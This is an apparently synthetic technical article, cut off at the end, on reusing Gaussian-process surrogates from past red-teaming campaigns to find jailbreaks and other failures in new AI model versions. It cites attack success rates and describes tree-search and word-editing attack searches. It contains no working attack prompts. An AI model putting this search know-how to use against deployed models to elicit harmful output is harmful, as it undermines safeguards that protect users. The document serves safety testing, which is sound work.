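# Reusing surrogate models from past red-teaming to test new versions of an AI model

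## The cost of testing each new version, and how a surrogate reduces it

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find inputs that make it fail. A failure may be working instructions for a crime, an insult, or a file deleted by an agent (a model that acts through software tools). Testers send an input, score how bad the result is, and use the score to decide what to try next. A red-teaming campaign is one such search, run against one version of a model with a limited number of tries.

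Developers replace their models often, and a red-teaming campaign's results describe only the version that the testers attacked. Testers can avoid repeating some of the work by keeping a surrogate, a statistical model that is fitted to the old campaign's results and predicts, with little compute, which inputs cause failures. The technique comes from Bayesian optimization, a family of search methods for problems where each measurement takes a lot of time, compute or money.

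### Why an update reopens the search

A newer model is not reliably safer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three successive Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Two automated attacks ran at full scale on all three: a tree search, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt based on the answers, and a single persuasive rewording. The attack success rate, here the share of attempts that a panel of judge models confirmed as harmful, was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest. Franco changed the attacking model before testing Fable 5.1, so the direction of the rise is more reliable than its size. A stronger attacker cannot fully explain the rise, though, because the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests nearly halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

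Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. With the standing instructions that Anthropic's consumer app puts before each conversation, both models did so about 99.5% of the time. For testing purposes, a "version" therefore includes these instructions as well as the model, since changing either can change the failures.

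Other developers' updates are just as uneven. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks succeeded more often on later GPT and Claude models and less often on later Pixtral and Qwen models. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, and the newer Grok and GPT models did clearly worse.

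Developers therefore repeat old tests and also search for attacks again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes both a check against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its refusals) found in earlier testing periods and new rounds of automated red-teaming. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends a fixed test set plus a fresh one at each update. Running the fixed set takes a known amount of work, but the fresh search has no natural end, and a surrogate might shorten it.

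### What a query costs

A query is one test input sent to the model under test, whose answer is then scored. The cost of a query can include running the model, judging the answer, and paying a person to check the judgment.

The automated part of testing is cheap for an ordinary chat answer. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts one call to a judge model at about $0.014, for roughly 3,000 tokens (word fragments) read and 400 written. Agents cost far more to test because each query starts a whole session of work. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026), a shopping agent used an average of 417,000 tokens per trial. The simulated customer and the judge together used another 347,000, at a cost of $0.59 per trial. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000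 on 21,730 agent runs, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight standard benchmarks at roughly $800, which doesn't include any search for failures.

Real campaigns need thousands of queries. Anthropic reports that before the release of Fable 5.1, one outside team spent about 74 hours testing it with more than 6,500 requests, and another sent over 6,700 prompts. At the prices above, judging 6,700 chat answers would cost about $94, while 6,700 agent runs would cost over $12,000. Adaptive attacks need even more queries. One method in Franco's study allowed up to 12 rewrites in each of 8 parallel streams, or up to 96 calls per harmful request and about 750,000 for the full list. Franco abandoned that campaign against Fable 5.1 when the credits ran out.

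Then someone has to read the transcripts. The first outside team reported 11 candidate breaks, but when Anthropic reviewed them, one turned out to be the model finding and patching a vulnerability, which its policy permits. Skimming isn't enough, because in a sample that Franco read by hand, about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks opened with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied the harmful content.

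Counting queries rather than dollars makes these very different campaigns comparable. It also shows where saving queries is worth the effort. Brute force is affordable when the target is a chat model and a cheap judge is good enough. The case for a surrogate is much stronger when each query involves an agent run or human review.

### A surrogate for the failure score

Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of inputs that the testers could send, and let $f(x)$ be the failure score of input $x$ on the version under test. The function $f$, called the objective, is unknown. The testers can learn its value at a point only by querying the version, and they have $N$ queries. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, under the name Bayesian red teaming. They scored answers from −1 to 1 and counted anything above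 0 as a failure. Their largest pool held a million candidate inputs, and one of their experiments had a limit of 20,000 queries. Almost all of the pool has to go untested, so the testers need a way to guess the scores of inputs they haven't tried.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. Two ingredients define it. The mean function $\mu_0(x)$ is the guess about an input before any testing, often just a constant. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the scores of two inputs, and it sets how far a surprise at one should move the guess at the other. A common choice is

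$$k(x,x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the scores before testing and $\ell$ is the distance over which inputs stay similar. Text has no built-in distance, so testers first turn each input into a list of numbers, an embedding, that places similar sentences close together.

Suppose the testers have queried inputs $X = (x_1,\dots,x_n)$ and recorded scores $y$. A model can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so each score carries some noise, with variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule then gives a normal distribution for the score of any untested input $x$, with mean and variance

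$$\mu_n(x) = \mu_0(x) + k(x,X)\,(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\,(y-\mu_0(X)),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}\,k(X,x).$$

Here $K$ holds the kernel values between the tested inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $y-\mu_0(X)$ lists the differences between the scores and the initial guesses. The kernel values determine how much of each difference applies to $x$, and the inverse matrix keeps two near-identical tests from counting double. The first formula gives the posterior mean and the second gives the posterior variance. Once the kernel is fixed, the variance depends on which inputs were tested but not on their scores, because $y$ does not appear in the second formula.

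Take three tested inputs, A, B and C, with scores 0.3, −0.1 and −0.9 on the scale from −1 to 1, so that only A failed. (The numbers are invented.) The initial guess for every input is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that there is no noise and that the kernel treats A, B and C as unrelated to one another. An untested input D has a correlation of 0.6 with A, 0.5 with B and 0.1 with C. The three surprises are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.4, so the prediction for D is

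$$-0.5 + 0.6(0.8) + 0.5(0.4) + 0.1(-0.4) = 0.14.$$

The variance shrinks from 0.16 to $0.16\,(1-0.6^2-0.5^2-0.1^2) = 0.061$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.25. The surrogate now estimates a 71% chance of failure on D, before anyone has sent D to the model. For an input unrelated to all three tests, the estimate stays at 11%.

### Choosing the next query

An acquisition function turns such predictions into a decision about what to test next. The most common one is expected improvement: the average amount by which a new score would beat the best score so far, $f_n^*$, counting a worse score as zero. It has a closed form,

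$$\mathrm{EI}_n(x) = \Delta\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(x)}\right) + \sigma_n(x)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_n(x)}\right), \qquad \Delta = \mu_n(x) - f_n^*,$$

in which $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. As Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, explains, the value rises both with the predicted score and with the uncertainty, so the rule sometimes picks an input that looks bad for the model and sometimes one about which little is known. For D, the best score so far is 0.3 and $\Delta$ is −0.16, which gives an expected improvement of 0.038. The unrelated input gets 0.003.

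The testers first query some inputs picked at random and fit the GP to the results. They then compute the acquisition function for each candidate, query the input with the highest value, add its score to the record and fit the GP again. They repeat these steps until the query budget runs out. If D scored −0.4, well below its prediction, the next fit would lower the predictions for similar inputs and the search would move elsewhere. Between queries, the testers run only the surrogate, which takes almost no compute compared with an agent run.

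According to Frazier, the standard method works comfortably with up to about 20 input dimensions and a few hundred evaluations. Sentence embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, and red-teaming budgets run to thousands of queries, so the method needs some adaptation to work on language models.

### Worst failure, many failures, or failure rate

Whether a query is good depends on what the testers want to find. The standard loop is designed to find the maximum of $f$, which is the single worst failure. Here are three candidates from the example above. One is a near-copy of A, with a correlation of 0.95 with A and none with B or C.

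| Untested input | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Expected improvement | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, resembles A and B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.038 | 71% |
| Near-copy of A | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.032 | 98% |
| Unrelated to A, B and C | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.003 | 11% |

Testers who want the worst failure should query D. If they only want a long list of failures, they should query one near-copy after another, but this will give them many versions of a failure they already know. Lee and colleagues therefore define the aim of red-teaming as finding many *diverse* failures, and subtract a penalty for repetition from the score. The problem is older than language models. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods built to find a failure of a vehicle or robot tend to converge on one failure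 and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

Estimating how often failures occur is a different job again. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define the failure probability as an average over the inputs that the system is likely to meet. In the notation used here,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)>0\}\big],$$

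where $p$ describes how likely each input is in use and the bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A campaign that hunts for failures cannot read this number off its own results, because it chose its inputs for being likely to fail. It has to reweight them, or else test a sample drawn from $p$. Even Franco's 8.19% is a rate over a list of harmful requests under two particular attacks, and says little about how often an ordinary user would meet a harmful answer. The goals do overlap: *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) sets out to estimate the failure probability and collects individual failures, including the most likely one, along the way.

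Red-teamers usually want to find diverse failures or estimate a failure rate, and a surrogate's errors affect these goals differently. When testers search for failures, a wrong prediction wastes a query, but the model's actual answer exposes the mistake. If they compute a failure rate from the surrogate's predictions, a wrong prediction about an untested input is included in the result uncorrected.

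### Reusing the last campaign's surrogate

The loop works worst at the start, when the GP has only a handful of scores. Its predictions are inaccurate, and its choices of what to test next are little better than random. *Transfer Learning for Bayesian Optimization* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem slow convergence and surveys methods that use data from earlier, related searches to address it. In red-teaming, the earlier version of the model is the source and the new version is the target. Can the surrogate from the source campaign replace part of the campaign on the target?

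An old surrogate can help test a new version if the two versions' objectives are correlated, so that inputs that scored high on the old version also tend to score high on the new one. The task correlation, $\rho$, measures this on a scale from −1 to 1. An update that lowers every score by the same amount leaves $\rho$ at 1, and the old surrogate still ranks the candidates correctly. An update that fixes one kind of failure and introduces another lowers $\rho$. Bai and colleagues claim only that good and bad regions "may still share some correlation" with those of previous tasks.

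Suppose the scores of A, B and C came from the old version. If $\rho$ is close to 1, testers of the new version can start with D and skip the three queries that led to it. If the developer has since trained the model to refuse anything like A, the 71% is out of date. The variance doesn't reflect this change, because it shrinks around every recorded input, whichever version produced the score. A tester who adds the old scores to the new GP as if they came from the new version will then get wrong predictions with low variance, and the search may well take longer than one that starts without the old scores. Researchers call this negative transfer.

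Both outcomes appear in Franco's results for Opus 4.8 and its successor in the study, Fable 5. Tree search succeeded most often in the child safety category against both models, at 18.6% for Opus 4.8 and 10.2% for Fable 5, so testers using a surrogate from the Opus 4.8 campaign would have focused on the right category for Fable 5. They would also have focused on requests to develop software exploits, one of the categories where Opus 4.8 was weakest. Across the two attacks, 21.9% of those attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Fable 5.

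## Building a surrogate of one model's failures

How much of an old campaign testers can reuse depends on how they ran it and what they kept. Bayesian red teaming, the method of Lee and colleagues, is a good example because they published nearly every setting. Their main target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with three billion parameters. It is tiny by 2026 standards, so the failure rates are outdated, but the design of the search is less so.

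### From a pool of inputs to a surrogate

The search needs a finite list of candidates because nobody can compute an acquisition function for every possible sentence. Lee and colleagues built several pools of candidates. They made the largest by having the language model Bloom write questions a person might ask someone else. Other pools came from published dialogue datasets, such as the 116,000 utterances of ConvAI2. A small pretrained network turned each input into a sentence embedding, and a classifier for offensive dialogue scored the chatbot's answers.

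The surrogate was a GP with a Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions than the kernel given earlier. It had a separate length-scale for each embedding dimension, so the GP could learn which dimensions matter for failures. Each campaign began with 50 random queries and then ran in rounds, each of which consisted of choosing ten inputs, sending them to the chatbot and refitting the GP. A budget of 20,000 queries allowed 1,995 rounds.

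Refitting the GP this often would be slow, because the time to invert the kernel matrix grows with the cube of the number of tested inputs. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted the GP to at most 1,000 of them. Their procedure starts with a random tested input and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already in the subset. This makes the inversion about 8,000 times faster than using all 20,000 inputs, and a full search of ConvAI2 took three hours on one graphics card. However, by the end of the search, the fit leaves out 95% of the recorded scores.

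The procedure sends all ten queries in a batch together, so it can't use the result of one to choose another. To avoid sending ten near-copies, it takes the 200 candidates with the highest acquisition values and starts the batch with the one with the highest value. It then adds the candidates whose scores the GP could least predict from the scores of those already in the batch.

### Collecting many failures instead of one

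Lee and colleagues changed expected improvement in two ways. With their penalty for repetition, the quantity to maximise becomes

$$L(x) = f(x) - \lambda\, g(x),$$

where $g(x)$ measures how much the wording of $x$ and of the failures found so far overlaps. The testers can compute $g$ before they send anything, so the penalty lowers the predicted score and leaves the variance alone. The weight $\lambda$ rises by 1% after any round in which the collected failures are more repetitive than a preset limit, and falls again once they are comfortably below it.

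The other change caps each recorded score at 0, the threshold for a failure, when the procedure looks up the best result so far. Suppose the worst answer yet scored 0.9. Ordinary expected improvement would give almost no value to a candidate with a predicted score of 0.3, even though it would probably be a new failure. With the cap, that candidate counts as an improvement of about 0.3, less any penalty for repetition. The search can therefore keep collecting milder failures after it has found a very bad one.

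The method has two versions. The selecting version sends inputs from the pool unchanged. The editing version can first replace up to three words in an input, and it uses two surrogates. The selector predicts the highest score a pool input could reach after such an edit, and the editor predicts the score of a particular edited wording. The method uses the selector to choose the starting sentence and the editor to choose the changes, so testers don't have to evaluate every edit of every sentence in the pool.

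### What the surrogate gained

The table gives the share of 20,000 queries to BlenderBot-3B that triggered a failure. Results that involve randomness are averages over three runs. "Ranking" scores the inputs themselves with the offensiveness classifier and sends the most offensive ones first, without any learning.

| Pool | Random | Ranking | Selecting | Selecting, with the input's own score | Editing |
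|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (1,000,000 inputs) | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 39.1% |
| OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 44.0% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 65.2% |

On the Bloom pool, that means about 160 failures for random queries, 2,060 for the selecting version and 7,820 for the editing version. But random sampling is a weak baseline. On the OPT-66B pool, the ranking rule found more than three times as many failures as the plain selecting version. When Lee and colleagues added the input's own offensiveness score to the surrogate's features, the surrogate did better than the ranking rule, but only barely on the two smaller pools. A ranking that uses only the inputs needs no queries and no old campaign, so testers who want to know whether an old surrogate helps should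 compare it with such a ranking as well as with a fresh start.

The selecting version's rate on ConvAI2 was low partly because it was running out of failures to find, while the editing version could make new ones. If 1.1% of the pool fails, the pool holds only about 1,300 failures. The search found about 860 of them, or two thirds, after testing a sixth of the pool.

Some of these failures were false positives. Lee and colleagues took 500 queries from an editing run on ConvAI2 and asked three people to judge each exchange. The classifier had flagged 224 of them as failures, but a majority of the judges agreed with only 131 of those flags. A surrogate fitted to the classifier's scores learns the classifier's mistakes along with the chatbot's failures.

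They also attacked a second chatbot, GODEL-large, with the same pools and budget. On the Bloom pool, random queries made the chatbot fail 1.8% of the time, compared with 17.9% for the selecting version and 36.8% for the editing version. They fitted a new surrogate for each model, so the results show that the method works on both chatbots, but they don't show whether a surrogate from one would have helped with the other.

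### Surrogates that learn from other models

By 2026, some surrogates no longer start from nothing. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a system from Google DeepMind, learn the GP's mean and kernel from the results of other models on the same inputs. If $y_{ij}$ is the score of earlier model $i$ on input $j$, and there are $N$ earlier models, then

$$\hat\mu(x_j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{ij}, \qquad \hat k(x_j,x_l) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(y_{ij}-\hat\mu(x_j)\big)\big(y_{il}-\hat\mu(x_l)\big).$$

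Two inputs now count as similar if the earlier models tended to fail on both or on neither, even if their wording is very different. The formula needs several earlier models, because the covariance is undefined when $N=1$. A tester with only one past campaign has to use embeddings instead, which *ProEval* can also use.

The search rule also differs. It queries the input with the largest variance among those the GP predicts will fail. Of the three candidates compared in the previous section, it would choose D. The near-copy of A is also likely to fail, but its predicted score has lower variance.

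Huang and colleagues let this search query Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 times. On a fixed pool of reasoning questions, 48% of its queries found a failure, meaning a wrong answer rather than a harmful one, compared with 17.3% of random queries. On school mathematics the figures were 30% and 7%. The search did slightly worse with embeddings tuned on other models' results, at 46% on reasoning and 28% on mathematics, so the experiment shows a gain from choosing queries well but none from that tuning. When the surrogate guided a language model in writing new questions, one variant found failures less often on the reasoning task than unguided writing did (26% against 30.3%).

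The old results helped much more with estimating failure rates. Huang and colleagues treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a new model and tested it on 1% of the reasoning benchmark. Using the prior from other models, they estimated its failure rate to within 1.1 percentage points, while random sampling was off by 6.2. Accuracy depended heavily on the source model. Gemma-3-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other with errors below 1 point, but using Gemini 3 Pro as the source gave errors above 7. All three come from Google, so a shared developer, or even a shared name, doesn't guarantee that one model will predict another well. *ProEval* groups models by their past scores and gives no estimate if the target's group has fewer than three members.

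A smaller language model can also serve as the surrogate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) used small models to choose which test items to label for larger ones. When the small model was too weak to be informative, the error was about the same as with random sampling. Huang and colleagues saw a much larger penalty from a badly chosen source. The method in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) needs a surrogate that is much cheaper than the target and finds the same items difficult. The previous version of a model might meet both conditions, and the testers have already paid for its scores.

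*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) handles long embeddings by compressing them to a few dimensions before fitting a GP. It applies the GP to whole capabilities instead of single prompts, which also shortens the list of candidates.

Other recent tools also search adaptively. *STELLAR* (2026) varies a fixed set of linguistic and semantic features of the input, and found substantially more failures than random search. Its successor, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026), rewards variety. On all five systems tested, it found fewer failures but more types of failure, the same trade-off that $\lambda$ controls in Bayesian red teaming. *CART* (2026) uses each test to help choose the next. On every target with a baseline, it found more failures than replaying its starting tests did, and the gap was widest for agents.

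Reuse across versions of one model has had a more limited test. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes using an older version's results as a prior for the newer one. In its simulation, the prior made rankings more accurate when there were few new trials. However, the simulation used sets of biased coins in place of models, and changed their biases to represent an update.

### Graded and pass/fail scores

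Lee and colleagues gave each answer a graded score, while Huang and colleagues recorded 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The choice matters most at the start of a campaign. In the Bloom pool, where 0.8% of inputs fail, 50 random queries will contain no failures about two-thirds of the time. Pass/fail scoring would then produce 50 identical results, which give the surrogate no basis for ranking candidates. Graded scores still distinguish an answer at −0.2 from one at −0.9, so the search can move towards the first.

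The mathematics changes as well. The formulas for the GP's mean and variance assume that a score is a smooth function plus normally distributed noise, which a column of zeros and ones is not. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) describes the standard remedy: place the GP on a hidden score $f$, which sets the chance of failure,

$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \Phi\big(f(x)\big).$$

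A hidden score of 0 means a 50% chance of failure, and −1.28 means a 10% chance. The task correlation $\rho$ is then the correlation between the two versions' hidden scores. The posterior no longer has an exact formula, so the testers have to approximate it. *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025) does this in vision experiments, where a person's yes/no answers are used to find which stimuli they cannot tell apart from a reference.

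Instead of using that remedy, Huang and colleagues treated their zeros and ones as graded scores with normal noise, which keeps the formulas exact. They also tried a GP classifier with a hidden score, but it often did worse. On the reasoning benchmark, its estimate of the failure rate was off by 16.5 points. This is weak evidence against the standard method because they tested only one approximation on a few benchmarks, and they don't regard the question as settled.

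If a model's answers vary, a single pass is weak evidence that an input is safe. If an input causes a failure one time in ten, five tries will all pass 59% of the time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) uses five tries per prompt and features of the prompt to predict where more sampling would expose a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that a query produces the behaviour, which is also a graded score.

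Graded scores require a judge that grades reliably. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, the automated judge matched human labels on 80% of responses even on the simpler task of separating failures from the rest, and the study didn't use it for finer grading. When reliable grades are available, testers can learn more from them about an update than from pass/fail labels, because they can see an input's score move from −0.8 to −0.1 before it becomes a failure. But they need to score both versions with the same classifier, or a change of classifier will look like a change in the model.

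### What a finished campaign leaves behind

Bai and colleagues sort transfer methods by which part of the search uses the old information: the initial points, the search space, the surrogate or the acquisition function. A red-teaming campaign like those Lee and colleagues ran produces information that can be used in each of the four.

| What remains | Where it can be reused | Dependence on the old version's failures |
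|---|---|---|
| Input pool and embeddings | Search space | None, if the testers built the pool without querying the model |
| Kernel settings | Surrogate | Indirect: how fast scores changed between similar inputs |
| Scored inputs | Surrogate, acquisition function | Direct |
| Fitted posterior | Surrogate, acquisition function | Direct |
| Known failures | Initial points | Direct |

**Initial points.** Testers can replace some of the 50 random queries with inputs that failed on the old version. (Resending all the recorded inputs is replay, which needs no surrogate.) A bad start directly wastes at most 50 queries, but it can also skew the surrogate's early fits. *An Empirical Study on Ensemble-Based Transfer Learning Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) tested such warm starts, mostly for tuning machine-learning models. In one comparison, they gave the best result on seven of nine benchmarks. In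 another, a warm start led for the first few rounds, but searches with random starts then improved faster.

Reusing the whole pool requires no assumption about which inputs fail. Several methods in the survey shrink the search space by removing regions that looked unpromising in earlier tasks. This is reasonable when the goal is to find one good setting for a database, but it is dangerous in red-teaming, because an update can introduce failures where the old version was safe, and testers will miss them if they have removed those regions.

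Reusing the kernel settings relies on a very different assumption from reusing the old scores. A kernel describes how quickly scores change between similar inputs, but doesn't specify which inputs score high. Two functions drawn independently from the same GP have the same kernel and a $\rho$ of 0. The kernel settings can therefore remain useful after an update that moves the failures elsewhere, provided that failures still cluster to about the same degree. However, the settings may be rough estimates, since Lee and colleagues had at most 1,000 points to fit a length-scale for every dimension of the embedding.

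Testers who reuse the posterior mean assume that the same inputs will fail again. They should keep the full list of scored inputs so they can rebuild the posterior, because the saved GP contains only a subset of those inputs. They also have to handle scores on different scales, and Bai and colleagues describe methods that standardise each task's scores or replace them with ranks. Ranks would still be usable after an update that made every answer a little safer, but they don't preserve the zero that separates a failure from a pass.

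The old surrogate can also inform the acquisition function while staying separate from the new surrogate. In one method from the survey, the value of a candidate is a weighted average of its expected improvement on the target and the improvement that the old surrogates predict. Bai and colleagues consider this useful because the old information can count for less as new scores come in. *Transfer Learning Architectures for Scalable Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) compared acquisition rules across eleven transfer surrogates and nine benchmarks. The most robust default was a greedy rule, which always queries the candidate with the best prediction and ignores the uncertainty. The paper's explanation is that exploration can waste expensive queries when the transferred mean already ranks the candidates well. Testers of a new version don't yet know whether it does, and if the ranking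 is out of date, a greedy search will spend its first queries on failures that the developer has already fixed.

These routes affect different parts of the search, so testers can combine them. The most cautious combination keeps the old pool and kernel settings and starts with 50 new random queries. It doesn't assume that any particular input still fails, but it gives up most of what testers learned from the old campaign.

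## How a multitask surrogate passes information from the old version to the new

A multitask GP is a single surrogate fitted to both versions' scores, and the task correlation $\rho$ determines how heavily it discounts the old ones. It covers the range between adding the old scores to the new GP unchanged, which treats the two versions as the same model, and starting with an empty GP, which treats them as unrelated.

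### One covariance for both versions

An ordinary GP needs a covariance between any two inputs. A multitask GP also needs a covariance between the score of one input on one version and the score of another input on another version. The standard way to get it is to assume that every version's objective is a different mixture of the same hidden functions. Let $u_1, u_2, \dots$ be independent draws from a GP with mean zero and kernel $k$, scaled so that $k(x,x)=1$. The objective of version $t$ is then

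$$f_t(x) = \mu_t + \sum_j a_{tj}\,u_j(x).$$

The hidden functions are independent, so only the terms that pair a function with itself contribute to the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(f_t(x), f_{t'}(x')\big) = \Big(\sum_j a_{tj}a_{t'j}\Big)k(x,x') = B(t,t')\,k(x,x').$$

The matrix $B$ has one row and one column for each version. Its diagonal entry $B(t,t)$ is the variance of version $t$'s scores, and the task correlation is

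$$\rho = \frac{B(t,t')}{\sqrt{B(t,t)\,B(t',t')}}.$$

Geostatisticians call this the intrinsic coregionalization model. *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction* (Bonilla, Chai and Williams) brought it into machine learning. The formulas for the posterior mean and variance stay the same, except that the list includes scores from both campaigns and $B(t,t')\,k(x,x')$ replaces the kernel. Each version has its own mean $\mu_t$, which absorbs any uniform shift in the scores.

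The model rests on two strong assumptions. The first is that all versions share one kernel, so failures cluster to the same degree before and after the update. The second is that each pair of versions has a single $\rho$, so the update preserves the old pattern of failures equally well for every kind of input.

The example from the first section shows the effect of $\rho$. The old version scored 0.3 on input A, −0.1 on B and −0.9 on C, and D was an untested input similar to A and B. Suppose the new version has the same mean of −0.5 and standard deviation of 0.4, and nobody has queried it yet. Its predicted score is $-0.5 + 0.64\rho$ for D and $-0.5 + 0.8\rho$ for A.

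| $\rho$ | Predicted score of A | Chance that A fails | Predicted score of D | Chance that D fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.14 | 71% |
| 0.9 | 0.22 | 90% | 0.08 | 61% |
| 0.5 | −0.10 | 39% | −0.18 | 31% |
| 0.3 | −0.26 | 25% | −0.31 | 21% |
| 0 | −0.50 | 11% | −0.50 | 11% |

As $\rho$ falls, the predictions move towards the mean and the uncertainty grows. At $\rho = 0.5$, the surrogate no longer predicts that A will fail, but A is still more than three times as likely to fail as an input we know nothing about.

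### What one old score is worth

It helps to convert an old score into an equivalent query on the new version. Rescale both objectives to mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that there is no noise. If the source scored $y$ at input $x$, the target's score at $x$ has a mean of $\rho y$ and a variance of $1-\rho^2$. Write $f_T$ for the target objective. Under the model, the old score is

$$y = \rho\, f_T(x) + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;h(x),$$

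where $h$ is a function with variance 1 that has nothing to do with the target. Dividing by $\rho$ gives

$$\frac{y}{\rho} = f_T(x) + \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is the target's true score plus an error, so an old score gives as much information about the new version as querying it with noise variance $(1-\rho^2)/\rho^2$. This variance is about 0.23 at $\rho=0.9$, 3 at $\rho=0.5$ and 10 at $\rho=0.3$. The scores themselves have a variance of 1, so at $\rho=0.5$ the error in an old score is larger than the differences between inputs that testers want to detect.

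Real answers vary between tries, which makes old scores noisier still. If each query has noise variance $\tau^2$, the equivalent noise of an old score is $(1-\rho^2+\tau^2)/\rho^2$. With $\tau^2=0.5$, this is 0.85 at $\rho=0.9$ and 5 at $\rho=0.5$, so by this measure an old score is worth about 59% of a new query in the first case and 10% in the second.

Ten old scores at $\rho=0.5$ don't make up for one new query, because the error $h(x)$ is a smooth function of the input. If the developer has patched A, the old scores of ten near-copies of A are all too high, and averaging them doesn't remove the error. Chai's *Generalization Errors and Learning Curves for Regression with Multi-task Gaussian Processes* proves that without any target queries, the variance at an input can't fall below $1-\rho^2$ times its starting value, however many source scores there are. Even a complete record of the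 old version's failure map would therefore reduce the standard deviation by only 13% at $\rho=0.5$, compared with 56% at $\rho=0.9$.

A weak correlation can still help testers find rare failures. Suppose that scores on both versions follow a normal distribution and that 0.8% of inputs fail on each, the share among random queries in Lee and colleagues' largest pool. An input that barely failed on the old version then has a 29% chance of failing on the new one if $\rho=0.9$, 8% if $\rho=0.5$ and 4% if $\rho=0.3$. Even at $\rho=0.3$, testers who start with such inputs would find failures about five times as often as with random queries. However, the calculation assumes that $\rho$ is the same for failing inputs as for the rest of the pool, which is doubtful if the developer trained the new version on those failures.

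The advantage also fades as the new campaign goes on. In *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, Ashton and Sollich (2012) found that once there are many examples, data from other tasks barely reduce prediction error unless $\rho$ is close to 1. The effect is most extreme for very smooth objectives, such as those described by the squared exponential kernel in the first section. Most of the queries saved by using old scores should therefore be saved early in a campaign. Both this analysis and Chai's assume that the kernel and $\rho$ are known, so they are optimistic about what testers can achieve in practice.

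### Sending an old input to the new version

Suppose that the testers now query A on the new version and that there is no noise. The old score for A obviously adds nothing to what they know about A. Less obviously, it adds nothing about D either. The covariance that remains between D's score on the target and A's score on the source, once A's target score is known, is

$$\rho\,k(D,A) - k(D,A)\cdot\rho = 0.$$

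The first term is the original covariance between the two scores. The second is the part of that covariance that A's new score already accounts for, which is all of it. Bonilla and colleagues proved more generally that, without noise, old scores have no effect on predictions for the target if the testers have queried the target at all the same inputs.

As a result, if testers replay every old input on a new version that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a multitask GP makes the same predictions as a GP that uses only the new scores, as long as both have the same kernel settings. The old scores can still help estimate those settings, and the pairs of scores are the most direct evidence about $\rho$.

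When target queries are noisy, the old scores remain useful. A single target query with noise variance 0.5 reduces the variance at an input from 1 to 0.33. Adding a noise-free old score at the same input reduces it further, to 0.14 if $\rho=0.9$ but only to 0.30 if $\rho=0.5$.

Testers therefore face a trade-off. Old scores are most useful for inputs that nobody has sent to the new version, but testers have to send some of the same inputs to both versions to find out whether they can rely on those scores.

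### The first use in Bayesian optimization

Swersky, Snoek and Adams (2013), in *Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, used the multitask GP to guide a search for good settings for machine-learning models, where each query means training a model and measuring its error. They loaded the scores from a finished search, then used expected improvement to choose new queries, all on the new task. They averaged over plausible values of the task matrix and kernel settings instead of fixing $\rho$ in advance, and allowed only positive correlations.

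They tested this on four pairs of tasks:

- The first was a standard two-dimensional test function, with a copy shifted by 10% along either axis.
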